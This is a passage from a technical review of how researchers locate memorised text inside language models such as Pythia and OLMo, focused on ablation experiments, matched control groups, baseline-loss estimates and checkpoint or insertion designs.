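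To test whether the method had found weights that matter, the researchers ranked the weights by how much they lowered the loss on the 64 memorised sequences, then set the top-ranked ones to zero in the final model. They left out the embeddings, because zeroing those damaged performance on the controls as quickly as it stopped recitation. Zeroing 0.02% of the non-embedding weights (roughly 160,000) brought extraction close to zero when the rankings were based on the first 2,000 training steps, and 0.002% was enough when they came from later checkpoints. Loss on the controls rose by less than 0.1, except when the researchers zeroed the largest sets of weights.

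The edit is very small, but the researchers chose the weights using the same 64 sequences they tested it on. To show that the weights support recitation in general, they would need to test the edit on a second set of memorised sequences. They could also use the duplicated controls to run the baseline suggested above for the GPT-Neo edit, selecting the weights with controls instead of memorised text.

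### One attention head in the first layer

Most of the selected weights were in attention layers, so the researchers switched off whole heads, one at a time, in the three attention layers where updates from different sampled sequences agreed most. Most heads made little difference, but removing head 0 of layer 0 left the model able to reproduce only 5 recited sequences and 1 recollected one, out of 64. Control loss rose by about 0.25. The researchers found such a head in models of up to 1B parameters, but not in models of 1.4B or more.

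A rise of 0.25 in loss multiplies perplexity by 1.28. For comparison, the difference in loss between Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B on Wikipedia articles is only about 0.09. The head is therefore clearly useful for text that the model has not memorised.

Slight general damage could also explain the loss of recitation here, as it could with the skipped attention layers. If errors on different tokens were independent, a model that still got 93% of the tokens right would reproduce only about 6 of 64 continuations in full. A fairer comparison would use the number of the model's own continuations of control text that changed. Eichin and colleagues recorded this number after each removal, but for this head they report only the change in loss.

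They relate the head to simple ways of processing context, such as copying, that models learn early in training, so their interpretation allows for a general function. First-layer heads in other models also have general functions, such as joining the pieces of split words in GPT-2. Huang and colleagues likewise concluded that recitation relies on general language abilities. On this evidence, recitation in small Pythia models depends on the head, but the head is probably not specific to recitation.

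The absence of such a head in larger models could be partly because the search covered a smaller share of their heads. Three layers contain 24 of the 128 heads in the 1B model, but only 48 of 384 at 1.4B and 96 of 1,024 at 2.8B. The number of heads per layer can't be the whole explanation, because the 410M model has the same arrangement of layers and heads as the 1.4B model. Independent evidence also suggests that the role of individual heads shrinks with model size. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* looked for heads that rank among the most important 20% for memorised text in every domain. It found two in the 1B model, one each in the 2.8B and 6.9B models, and none in the 12B model.

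In larger models, removing many attention heads at once stops most recitation. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, searched Pythia 2.8B for heads they could remove without making it worse at predicting Wikipedia articles.

| Pythia 2.8B | Heads removed | Sequences recited | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20,000 | 7.56 |
| Heads not needed for Wikipedia | 396 | 2,875 | 7.32 |
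| Random heads | 396 | 4,326 | 18.30 |

They conclude that memorisation is spread across the attention heads, partly because removing a different set, chosen with another benchmark, also reduced recitation. But the memorised sequences come from the public list, which is rich in code. The search preserved only the heads needed for encyclopaedia prose, so it may have removed heads that the model needs for any code. A control group of non-memorised code would test this. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro sampled non-memorised sequences to compare attention patterns, but they matched them only in number and leave a comparison matched on predictability to future work.

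### Controls matched on source instead of copies

Other studies from 2026 balance different properties. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a linear classifier on the internal activity of Pythia 70M to recognise memorised text that the classifier had not seen before. For one test, they scored 4,000 Pile documents by how much of each the model could reproduce. They took the top 30 as the memorised group and drew two control groups from the bottom, matching the mix of Pile components but not the duplication count.

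The 2026 study used the second control group, as Eichin and colleagues did, to see what differences arise without memorisation. It measured how accurately the classifier separated the two control groups and subtracted that from the classifier's accuracy on memorised text. The remaining advantage was as high as 41 percentage points. However, both control groups consist of text that the model predicts badly. The model got 98% of the tokens right in the memorised group and 35% in the controls, so the subtraction cannot remove an effect of predictability. The matched sources were also narrow, with 28 of the 30 memorised sequences coming from GitHub.

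A separate check in the same study used seven well-known texts, such as software licences, with paraphrases as controls. The classifier's average advantage was 32 percentage points in the trained model and 19 points in a version with random weights, which cannot have memorised anything. More than half of the apparent memorisation signal was therefore present without any training, although it was strongest in the later layers of the trained model and the first layers of the untrained one.

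Nik Khah tested the same 12 famous lines against two sets of controls to measure how much the choice of controls matters. OLMo-2 1B's loss gave a score of 0.83 when the controls were those lines with a word or two changed, and 0.94 when they were newly written modern sentences of similar length. The sample is too small to establish the exact difference.

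## Whether controls should be matched on perplexity

The 2026 studies that balanced copies or sources still compared memorised text with controls that were harder to predict. Choosing controls with equally low perplexity would remove this difference, but memorising a sequence lowers its perplexity, so perplexity is partly a measure of memorisation. There are good arguments for and against matching on it.

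### The case for matching

Parts of a model can respond to confidence, whatever its source. Some neurons adjust how strongly the model favours its most likely token, and gradients tend to shrink as the loss falls. Suppose the memorised group has an average loss of 0.2 nats per token and the controls have 2.5. The correct token then has a typical probability of 82% in the memorised group and 8% in the controls, so any component that tracks confidence or fluency will separate the two groups.

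A neuron that only tracks the loss could easily be mistaken for a memorisation component. Loss alone separated most memorised sequences from controls in the study by Eichin and colleagues, so such a neuron would separate them equally well. Switching it off would affect the model's predictions on all easy text, memorised or not. Researchers could detect the mistake only by using controls that the model predicts as confidently as the memorised sequences.

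### The case against matching

A sequence counts as memorised when every token of its continuation is the model's top prediction, which usually requires a low loss. Choosing controls with the same loss therefore removes much of what distinguishes memorised text. If a component recites text by raising the probability of the correct tokens, it also lowers the loss, so a comparison at equal loss can hide its effect.

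Matching also restricts the controls to unusual text. A token that is not the model's first choice has a probability of at most one half, because another token is at least as likely, so its loss is at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. If the total loss on a 32-token continuation is below 0.69 (an average of 0.022 per token), every token must be the model's first choice, and greedy decoding will reproduce the whole continuation. No non-memorised control can therefore match a memorised sequence in that range.

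The minimum average loss is higher if the controls must be clearly non-memorised. Under the labelling rule suggested earlier, at most 24 of a control's 32 tokens may be the model's first choice. Each of the other eight has a probability of at most 50%, and so a loss of at least 0.69 nats, which means the average over all 32 cannot fall below 0.17. A control with an average of 0.2 would need eight tokens at almost exactly 50% and 24 others averaging about 96%, which would be very unusual text. The looser cut-off of 28 first-choice tokens lowers the minimum to 0.09.

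### Counterfactual memorisation and baseline perplexity

Low loss can have two causes. The text may be easy for any competent model, or this model may have learned it by training on it. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* separates the two by defining the counterfactual memorisation of a training document $x$ as

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big]$$

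Here $S$ is a random subset of the training data, $A(S)$ is the model trained on $S$, and $M$ measures how well that model predicts $x$. The first term is the average of $M$ over models trained with $x$, and the second is the average over models trained without it.

The researchers used the share of correctly predicted tokens as $M$. They trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of some two million documents, so about 100 models had seen any given document and 300 had not. One news item in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that training on it raised accuracy by 65 percentage points. Two notices about share options, nearly identical apart from the company, dates and prices, scored only 0.04. Very hard text also scored low, because even the models trained on it failed to learn it. These models made 60 passes over their data, so their scores do not show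 how large the effect is in Pythia.

The same idea works with loss. Let $B$ be the loss on a sequence for a comparable model that never trained on it, and $F$ the loss for the model under study. The effect of exposure is

$$G = B - F$$

and the baseline perplexity is $e^B$. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* points out that the extraction test has a hidden baseline too, since it assumes that the model could not have produced the sequence without training on it. This is reasonable for long, complex strings. For short or simple ones, the test mixes up memorisation with how easy the text is to predict.

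For localisation, "never trained on it" should mean that the training data contained no copy. Counterfactual memorisation does not require this, because leaving out one document still leaves its duplicates in the data. Removing one of the 2,303 copies of the HarperCollins address would change almost nothing, so the address would score close to zero even though Pythia reproduces it. In the study's own data, among documents with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39.

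### What equal final losses conceal

Suppose training on a sequence lowers its loss from 2.5 to 0.2 nats per token, and the model can now recite it. A researcher looks for a control whose loss also ends at 0.2. If the model has not memorised the control, training on it lowered its loss only a little, probably from about 0.3.

| | Baseline loss | Final loss | Effect of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
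| Memorised sequence | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Control with the same final loss | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Control with the same baseline loss | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

The memorised sequence and the first control both have a final perplexity of 1.22, but their baseline perplexities are 12.2 and 1.35. The memorised sequence might be a paragraph from a novel and the control a list of consecutive numbers. A control whose perplexity fell from 2.5 to 0.2 would avoid the mismatch, but the model would have learned it as thoroughly as the memorised sequence, so it would not be a real control.

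Since $B = F + G$, two groups with the same average final loss must differ in average baseline loss by exactly as much as they differ in the average effect of exposure. The more strongly the model has memorised one group, the larger this mismatch is.

Memorisation and baseline predictability both affect final loss. Final loss and baseline predictability can each affect the component's response, and memorisation may also affect it directly. Matching on final loss blocks the effect that memorisation has on the component through loss. This removes the false signal from confidence components, but also any real effect that works by raising confidence.

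Matching on final loss also creates a link between memorisation and baseline predictability, even if the two were unrelated in the corpus. If a low-loss sequence was not easy to predict to begin with, the model must have learned it. Similarly, among students with the same exam mark, those who revised most were probably weaker beforehand. Stuart's warning against matching on anything the treatment may have changed applies to both problems. Adding final loss to a regression causes them too.

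Three invented attention heads show what each comparison can detect. Each head scores 8 when its condition is met and 2 otherwise. The condition is a low final loss for the "confidence head", a low baseline loss for the "easy-text head", and a large drop in loss from training on the sequence for the "recall head". The table subtracts each head's score on the control from its score on the memorised sequence.

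| | Control with the same final loss | Control with the same baseline loss |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence head | 0 | +6 |
| Easy-text head | −6 | 0 |
| Recall head | +6 | +6 |

A researcher who used only baseline matching would mistake the confidence head for a memorisation component, and one who used only final-loss matching would think the easy-text head switches off during recitation. Of the three heads, only the recall head scores higher on memorised text in both comparisons, so a study with both control groups can rule out more than a study with one. A head that responded partly to confidence and partly to difficult text would also score higher in both, so the researcher would still have to switch off any head that does and check whether recitation gets worse.

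### Where low-perplexity controls exist

In Pythia, low-perplexity controls are easiest to find among highly duplicated text, where Prashanth and colleagues found almost no perplexity gap between memorised and non-memorised sequences. Templates are the other main source of these controls.

Retraining experiments show how low the baseline can be in such text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They collected every document whose first 25 tokens made the model produce the next 25 exactly, deleted those 50-token sequences from the data, and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted sequences.

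When the researchers also deleted any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the figure fell to about 1%. They searched the original data for a few of the sequences that the retrained models could still complete, and found near-duplicates of every one. After the stricter deletion, the remaining sequences were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The baseline for frequently duplicated text therefore depends heavily on whether near-copies count as copies. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) set up the same experiment with OLMo-2-1B, and many of the completed texts were again licences and boilerplate.

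Models can also assign high probability to text that has no exact match in the training data. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) had Pythia 6.9B continue excerpts from Wikipedia articles on four specialised topics. They then searched the Pile for every run of six generated tokens in which each token had a probability of at least 90%. Only 41% of the 4,701 runs occurred there. The share ranged from 25% for nuclear physics to 67% for drugs.

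The true figure is probably higher, because the search index used a different tokeniser from Pythia's and could miss text that was there. About a fifth of the runs also repeated part of the prompt, so it is unsurprising that the model was confident about them. Wuhrmann and colleagues also calculated probabilities at the setting they used for generation, which inflates the probabilities of likely tokens. If only two tokens were possible, one at 90% would have about 82% without that adjustment. Even with these reservations, a low perplexity over a few tokens is poor evidence that the model has memorised them. These runs cannot serve as controls, because the model generated them and a localisation study needs text from the training data.

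Low-perplexity controls are scarcest for recollected text, which is neither much copied nor a simple template. Matching on perplexity can therefore change the mix of memorised text in a study. Suppose that 1,000 memorised sequences have roughly the mix found in Pythia 12B, with 840 recited, 30 reconstructed and 130 recollected. If 90% of the first two kinds can be matched on final loss but only 10% of the recollected ones can, 796 sequences remain, of which 13 are recollected. The recollected share falls from 13% to 1.6%, leaving a sample made up almost entirely of boilerplate and other much-copied text.

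### Substitutes for the baseline

Measuring the baseline directly requires training more models. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) had to train a 124-million-parameter model 50 extra times to measure it for 50 sequences. *TRAP* (2026) describes a design that needs only two models, trained by the same recipe on complementary halves of the data, but warns that a single pair gives noisy estimates. Averaging over many models reduces the noise, but as *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* notes, the result then describes the architecture and not the particular model whose heads and weights a researcher wants to examine.

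Most studies of Pythia will have to estimate the baseline in some other way.

| Substitute | What it captures | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the prefix | General style and vocabulary | How predictable the continuation is |
| Smaller Pythia model | Text that is easy even for a weak model | Text that both models memorised, and patterns that only the larger one can follow |
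| Model trained on other data | Text that is easy for a similar model | Popular text in both corpora, and differences in ability |
| Earlier checkpoint | The same model before it met the sequence | Later general learning, and earlier copies or near-copies |
| N-gram model | Common phrases | Number patterns, meaning and distant context |
| Compressed length | Repetition within the sequence | Everything a model learns from other text |

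Prefix perplexity is the weakest of these, because an unpredictable prefix can lead to a very predictable continuation. The prefix was also in the training data, so its perplexity is not a true baseline.

A smaller Pythia model's loss is too low for passages copied many times, because it trained on the same text and even the 70M model memorised about half a million sequences. The loss is also too high for text that a more capable model would predict better.

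A model trained on other data avoids the first problem for text that is unique to the Pile. Ghosh and colleagues treat the accuracy of their reference model, OLMo-1B, as an upper bound on what Pythia could have predicted from context alone. This bound can be too low, because a model of similar size can still be worse at some kinds of text. If the two models have different tokenisers, researchers should compare the total loss on the same string instead of the loss per token.

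Pythia may provide a better reference model for a small part of the corpus. The standard models trained on about nine tenths of the Pile, while the deduplicated models trained on all of the deduplicated Pile. For a document in the tenth of the Pile that the standard models did not reach, the standard model has the same architecture and size as the deduplicated one but has not trained on that document. A researcher would have to use the data loader to confirm that the document was not reached, and check for copies of it in the data that the standard model did train on.

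An earlier checkpoint is closer to the final model than any of these, but it has learned less about language in general. One can correct for this by subtracting the later fall in loss on text that the model never trains on. If a sequence had a loss of 2.9 just before the model first saw it, and the loss on unseen text later fell by 0.4, the sequence's estimated baseline loss is 2.5. The correction is an average, so it works better for groups than for individual sequences.

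An n-gram model predicts each token from the few before it, using counts from the corpus. The researcher has to subtract the sequence's own copies from those counts, or a phrase that occurs only in that sequence will look perfectly predictable. Even then, the model would give a high loss to a list that counts from 181 to 202. Compressed length has the opposite weakness, because it reflects repetition but not whether a phrase is ordinary English. The Huffman coding that Prashanth and colleagues used also ignores order, so shuffling a sequence's symbols leaves its compressed length unchanged.

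### A baseline from unrelated prefixes

Tiwari and colleagues propose a substitute that needs only the model under study. They measure how likely the continuation $s$ is after its own prefix $p$, and divide by its average probability after $c$ other prefixes $q_i$ drawn from the training data:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P(s \mid p)}{\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} P(s \mid q_i)}$$

A high ratio means that the continuation is specific to this prefix. A stock phrase that could follow almost anything has a low ratio. The logarithm of the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation in the experiment with 50 retrained models, where the continuations were names of people, places and things from Wikipedia. In the largest OPT and Llama models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that would count as memorised under earlier definitions failed the new test.

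The ratio is less suitable for Pythia's 32-token continuations. If the prefix counts from 181 to 190, the numbers that follow are almost certain, but they are very unlikely after a random prefix, so the ratio would be enormous and a simple template would be classed as memorised. Long continuations also make the average hard to estimate. The paper proves that the average over $c$ prefixes has a standard error of at most $1/(2\sqrt{c})$, which is 0.005 for 10,000 prefixes. But a 32-token continuation with an average loss of 2.5 nats has a probability of about $10^{-35}$, so this bound is far too loose to show that the ratio is accurate.

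### How good a substitute has to be

Matching on an imperfect substitute removes only part of the baseline difference. Suppose the substitute correlates at $r$ with the true baseline within each group, its errors are random, and the values are normally distributed. Perfect matching then leaves a fraction $1 - r^2$ of the original difference, which is about half at $r = 0.7$. Matching on the average of two such substitutes with unrelated errors would leave about a third.

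It is useful to combine substitutes that have different weaknesses. A model trained on other data can predict number patterns that an n-gram model misses. But it may also give a rare legal passage a low perplexity because it memorised it, which is less likely with an n-gram model whose data excludes copies of the sequence. A smaller Pythia model and an earlier checkpoint would be a poorer combination, because both may have trained on copies of the same text.

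### Which match suits which question

| Research question | Match on | Leave free to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Which sequences does the model memorise? | Baseline loss | Final loss |
| What does training on a sequence change inside the model? | Baseline loss | Final loss |
| Does a component respond to memorisation or only to confidence? | Final loss | Baseline loss |
| Does an edit stop recitation without harming other confident predictions? | Final loss | Baseline loss |

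A localisation study usually has to answer both the second and the third question, so it should have two control groups. Both should match the memorised sequences on number of copies and text type. The first group should also match them on estimated baseline loss, and the second on the final loss of the continuation. For the second group, a cut-off of 28 correct tokens is more practical than 24, which excludes most controls with a low enough loss. The study should also report the second group's estimated baseline loss, because a large gap from the memorised sequences is expected.

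For recollected text, the second group may be too small to use. A study can then show that a component responds more to recollected text than to text that was equally hard at the start, but not whether the component responds to memorisation or to the confidence that comes with it.

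## Using the same sequence as its own control: injected text, checkpoints and model sizes

Good matches are scarcest for recollected text, because few unmemorised sequences have a similarly low perplexity. Researchers can avoid searching for similar text by using each sequence twice, once in a model that has learned it and once in a model that has not. The two groups then match in token rarity, length, text type and any unmeasured property of the text. However, two models that differ in what they have memorised usually differ in other ways too.

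### Two models from one checkpoint

Huang and colleagues kept the other differences small by training both models from the same Pythia checkpoint. They trained the control model on ordinary Pile text and the treatment model on the same text in the same order, except that new sequences replaced some of it at regular intervals.

Huang and colleagues collected 100 sequences of 256 tokens, all published after 2020 and so too recent for the Pile. The sequences came from Wikipedia, BBC News, scientific papers, novels and code in three new programming languages. The researchers searched the Pile and confirmed that no sequence shared more than 50 characters with it. They also made a shuffled version of each sequence, with the same tokens in random order.

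The experiment injected each sequence once in every 10,000 or 50,000 training examples. These rates were chosen from the sample counts so that the 160M model would memorise some sequences and not others. To fit training on one GPU, the examples were 256 tokens long instead of 2,048, so the same rate per example means eight times as many copies per token. The batches were also smaller, with 128 or 40 examples instead of 1,024, and in a separate test smaller batches led to more memorisation. The experiment therefore probably overstates how easily Pythia memorises text at these rates.

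Shuffling changes how predictable a text is but not which tokens it contains, so the shuffled sequences help separate the effect of predictability from that of rare tokens. With one exception, the models memorised longer stretches of the original text than of the shuffled text. However, perplexity fell faster on the shuffled sequences that they memorised. This fits the earlier distinction between exact reproduction, which is more likely for predictable text, and the reduction in loss, which can be larger for difficult text.

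A single exposure had little effect. When a sequence appeared only in the first of 200 batches of 128 examples each, the 6.9B model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of it, or about 5 if the text was shuffled. The learning rate was roughly twice what Pythia used at that stage, so one exposure during the original training would probably have had even less effect.

Comparison with the control model directly measures how much of a "memorised" sequence the model could have predicted anyway. In 120 sequences that the 160M treatment model had memorised, the control model also predicted about 25% of the tokens correctly. The sample included shuffled sequences, so the share for natural text is probably higher. A localisation study that averages over a whole continuation therefore includes many tokens that require no memorisation. Huang and colleagues excluded such tokens from their next experiment.

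### Swapping activity between the models

To find out where the two models differed, the researchers gave both the same prefix and copied internal activity from the treatment model into the control model. They then checked whether the control model produced the memorised next token. For the MLP block in a given layer, they compared three versions:

- **None:** the block works on the control model's own input, while the activity around it comes from the treatment model.
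- **Input:** the block also receives the treatment model's input, but processes it with the control model's weights.
- **Output:** the block's output comes from the treatment model as well.

If $p$ is the share of cases in which the control model produces the memorised token, then

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{input}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{output}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

If the values for the three versions were 10%, 34% and 50% (invented numbers), $R$ would be (34 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 24/40, or 60%. Given the right input, the control model's block would achieve 60% of what the treatment model's block does, even though the control model never trained on the sequence. The test for attention works the same way.

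In most layers, $R$ was above 50% for both attention and MLP blocks, but it was only about 30% for the MLP blocks in layers 1 and 3 and the attention in layers 1 and 4, counting from zero. Huang and colleagues conclude that recitation mostly reuses general language computation and that these four components probably store some memorised information. They also found that a model could memorise text with its attention heads frozen. A head can therefore be involved in recitation without having changed to store the text, which may be true of the rare-token head in GPT-Neo.

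The text is the same in both models, so a difference in code or rare words cannot explain the low values in these layers. The high values elsewhere are weaker evidence, because most of the models' weights had little time to diverge after 80,000 shared training steps. Text that recurs throughout pretraining could change more of the network. The swaps also rarely produced more than one or two memorised tokens, so they provide little evidence about how a model reproduces a whole passage.

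Directly comparing activity in the two models has the same weakness as matching on baseline loss. The treatment model has a lower final loss on the injected text, so a neuron that only tracks confidence would respond differently in the two models. To rule this out, a researcher still needs ordinary text that the control model predicts as confidently as the treatment model predicts the injected text.

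### Before and after the sequence occurs

Pythia's checkpoints allow a version of this comparison that takes less compute. If a sequence occurs only once in training, at step 50,500, the model trains on it between the checkpoints at steps 50,000 and 51,000. If the earlier checkpoint already completes the sequence, as with a list of liver-test abbreviations that Stanford AI Lab describes, the model did not memorise it from that occurrence.

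When the earlier checkpoint fails to reproduce the sequence, the sequence can serve as its own control. But the model also trains on about a million other sequences between adjacent checkpoints, and its general ability improves over longer gaps. Huang and colleagues found that later checkpoints memorised longer stretches of the same injected text after the same number of exposures. An attention head that responds more strongly at the later checkpoint may simply have become better at its usual function.

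*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* uses a correction from economics called difference in differences. The researcher measures the change on text that the model trained on between two checkpoints, then subtracts the change on text that it never trained on:

$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}})$$

Here $T$ is the average for the trained text and $U$ the average for the untrained text. The study applied the formula to the model's log-likelihood, but it works for any measurement. In this invented example, it is a head's average response:

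| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text trained on between the checkpoints | 3.0 | 5.0 | +2.0 |
| Text never trained on | 2.0 | 3.5 | +1.5 |
| Difference in differences | | | +0.5 |

A researcher who made only a before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole rise of 2.0 to memorisation, although the rise on text the model had not seen was three quarters as large.

The two groups can start at different levels, as they do here. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount if the model had not trained on the first group. It also assumes that training on a sequence has no effect before it happens. This assumption fails if the model has already seen other copies of the sequence.

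Pythia's training data is in random order, so a random sample from one stretch of training should resemble a sample from any other. The researchers used 14,300 training sequences, about 100 for every 1,000 steps, and 2,000 validation sequences. A localisation study, however, keeps only the sequences that the model later reproduces, and these may be the kind of text on which it was improving fastest anyway. If the memorised group in the example were mostly code, and the head's response to unseen code also rose by 2.0, the true effect would be zero. The untrained group therefore still needs to match the memorised one on text type and predictability. Researchers also need to check it for copies of training text, because a held-out document can contain a licence that appeared thousands of times in training.

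The method gives only an average for a group of sequences, so it can test whether a head responds to memorisation but can't determine which sequences belong in the memorised group.

### Copies, forgetting and latent memorisation

The more copies a sequence has, the harder it is to find a checkpoint that predates the first copy. If $n$ copies fall at random points in Pythia's 143,000 steps, the first occurs on average at step $143{,}000/(n+1)$. With five copies, this is around step 24,000. With 100, it is around step 1,400, when the model can barely write coherent text. The HarperCollins address, with 2,303 copies, would probably first appear within the first 100 steps. Checkpoint comparisons therefore work best for recollected text but are of little use for most of the text that Pythia memorises.

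The checkpoints are also too far apart to capture the immediate effect of training on a sequence. In the single-exposure test, recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after the model saw the sequence and then declined, but the next checkpoint comes an average of 500 steps after the model sees a sequence.

Forgetting complicates the choice of an "after" checkpoint. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* found that, during Pythia's first pass over the deduplicated Pile, training on a sequence had a larger immediate effect when the learning rate was higher. Much of that effect had disappeared by the end of the pass, when the models best remembered the sequences they had seen last. Larger models retained more, while the 70M model retained no detectable effect. Biderman and colleagues had found that a sequence's position in training made no difference to memorisation, but they counted exact reproductions,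 which are less sensitive to small changes in likelihood.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's official training with inserted documents and measured how much each insertion raised the document's log-likelihood per token. Their study shows how forgetting can be hidden in the final model.

| Position of the inserted document | Effect at its peak | Share remaining at the end |
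|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% |

Both groups end with an effect of about 0.018, but the early documents had a much larger effect at first, when the learning rate was high, and then lost most of it. A researcher who measured only the final model would wrongly conclude that nothing had been forgotten.

Some sequences become easier for a model to recite without further training on them. Duan, Khona and colleagues (*Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, 2025) tracked Pythia 1B's recall of complex sequences that it had apparently been trained on once. They gave the model 32 tokens and counted the edits needed to turn its output into the true next 64 tokens. Some sequences needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps.

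The researchers suspected that the model had already stored these sequences. They made 200 copies of the step-10,000 model, added a little random noise to the weights of each, and kept the best output. This recovered the sequences that surfaced later, whereas sampling 200 outputs from the unaltered model did not. Adding noise did not recover text that the model never memorised or had not yet seen.

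Near-copies may be part of the explanation. The researchers counted a passage as a repeat only if it shared at least 30 consecutive tokens with the original. Their printed examples include an automatic message from a chat channel and a website disclaimer, and both types of text often recur with small changes. The model could have learned much of the text from such copies before step 10,000, or they could have helped it reproduce the text later.

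An earlier checkpoint that fails the extraction test may already hold most of the text. Comparing it with the later one could then identify what makes recitation possible rather than where the text is stored. Duan and colleagues found that such latent sequences had much lower loss than other unmemorised text. It is therefore safer to use the earlier checkpoint as a control only if its loss on the sequence is no lower than its loss on similar unseen text.

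### A larger model that recites and a smaller one that does not

The Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order, so a sequence that only the larger of two models reproduces allows another comparison using identical text. By the earlier estimate, about 1.15 million sequences are on the 12B model's memorised list but not on the 1B model's.

Models of different sizes differ more in general ability than nearby checkpoints do, and their parts do not correspond. The 1B model has 128 attention heads and the 12B model has 1,440, so a given head in one has no counterpart in the other. A study can compare broader quantities, such as the share of the gradient in the lowest third of the layers, and apply the same correction. Suppose that this share is 6 percentage points higher in the larger model on text that only it reproduces, and 5 points higher on similar text that neither model reproduces.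 Memorisation then accounts for at most 1 point of the 6-point difference.

The correction assumes that model size would otherwise affect both groups of text equally, which may not be true. Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, found that larger models can be slower than smaller ones to memorise data with weak patterns or none. A difference between model sizes may therefore partly reflect how strong the patterns in the text are.

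Sequences that the weaker model recites and the stronger one does not are also useful. About 250,000 sequences are on the 6.9B model's list of memorised sequences but not on the 12B model's. For these, the model with less general ability is the one that has memorised the text, so a component that responds only to ability should show the opposite pattern from one that responds to memorisation. Sequences that an earlier checkpoint recites but the final model no longer does provide the same test within one model. For many sequences of both kinds, the failing model may be only slightly wrong, so a study should keep only those on which it gets several tokens wrong.

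Zhang and Emami's training objective, which rewards confident predictions, can vary memorisation without changing the training data or the model's size. As they increased the reward, accuracy rose on benchmark questions included in the training data and stayed about the same on others. But the reward applies to all training text, so a component that tracks confidence could also differ between models trained with different reward strengths.

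### Inserting text at random

In ordinary training data, texts with many copies differ from other texts in ways researchers cannot fully list. If researchers choose at random which texts to insert and how many times, texts with different numbers of copies otherwise differ only by chance. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) did this for models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Each "perturbed" model, trained with the inserted texts, has a standard counterpart trained without them.

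The texts include book passages, biographies, chats and test questions. The researchers randomly assigned each to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer texts at the higher counts. They first removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the texts, so that existing copies would not distort the counts. They inserted each copy between two ordinary documents and never split it across training sequences. The inserted text made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

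The earlier retraining experiments showed that removing exact copies does not guarantee that a text is new to the model. In *Train Once, Answer All*, a version of OLMo-2-1B retrained on modified data completed 74.4% of one set of sequences word for word without having seen them in that form. Random assignment also helps with this problem, because near-copies left in the corpus should be about equally common in every group.

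Random insertion has three advantages over matching. It balances unmeasured properties on average, including whatever leads a model to recollect one passage but not a similar one. Researchers also know exactly how many copies they inserted. Finally, they can measure each text's baseline loss on the standard model, which most Pythia studies can only estimate.

It does not make memorisation itself random. If a study takes the texts with 16 copies and compares those that the model recites with those it does not, the easier texts will again be overrepresented in the first group. The problem is smaller at the extremes. For passages from little-known books, Wei and colleagues measured how well loss separated inserted texts from those assigned zero copies in the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect):

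| Copies | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.0 |

Recitation usually requires more copies of a text than low loss does. But a study can compare all the texts with 256 copies to all those with none, whether or not the model recites them, which avoids selecting texts after the random assignment.

With fewer copies, the same comparison underestimates the effect, because only some of the inserted texts are memorised. A correction is to divide the difference in the component's average response $H$ by the difference in the share of texts recited, $r$:

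$$\frac{H_{64} - H_0}{r_{64} - r_0}$$

If the averages are 6.2 and 5.0, and the model recites 60% of the first group and none of the second, the estimated effect is (6.2 − 5.0)/0.6 = 2. This assumes that copying affects the component only through recitation. A text that the model has seen 64 times but cannot recite will still have changed its weights, so the estimate is probably too high.

Groups can also differ by chance, especially when they are small. To reduce this risk, *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) divided book excerpts into 12 groups of 2,810, with between 1 and 128 exposures, and balanced the groups on the excerpts' perplexity beforehand.

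### Why untreated text is still necessary

Comparing inserted text across two models can be misleading even when the control model is nearly perfect. Banaei and colleagues formed 7,814 pairs of documents matched on source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. Their control was the official OLMo run, whose training data was otherwise the same.

For arXiv papers, insertion itself raised log-likelihood by 0.0232 nats per token. Uninserted papers also gained 0.0421, probably because the model had trained on so many other inserted papers. An inserted paper's total gain was therefore about 0.065, of which roughly two thirds did not come from training on that particular paper. Random variation between training runs was much too small to explain the gain on uninserted papers, since two official runs that differed only in data order gave almost identical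 average scores on uninserted text.

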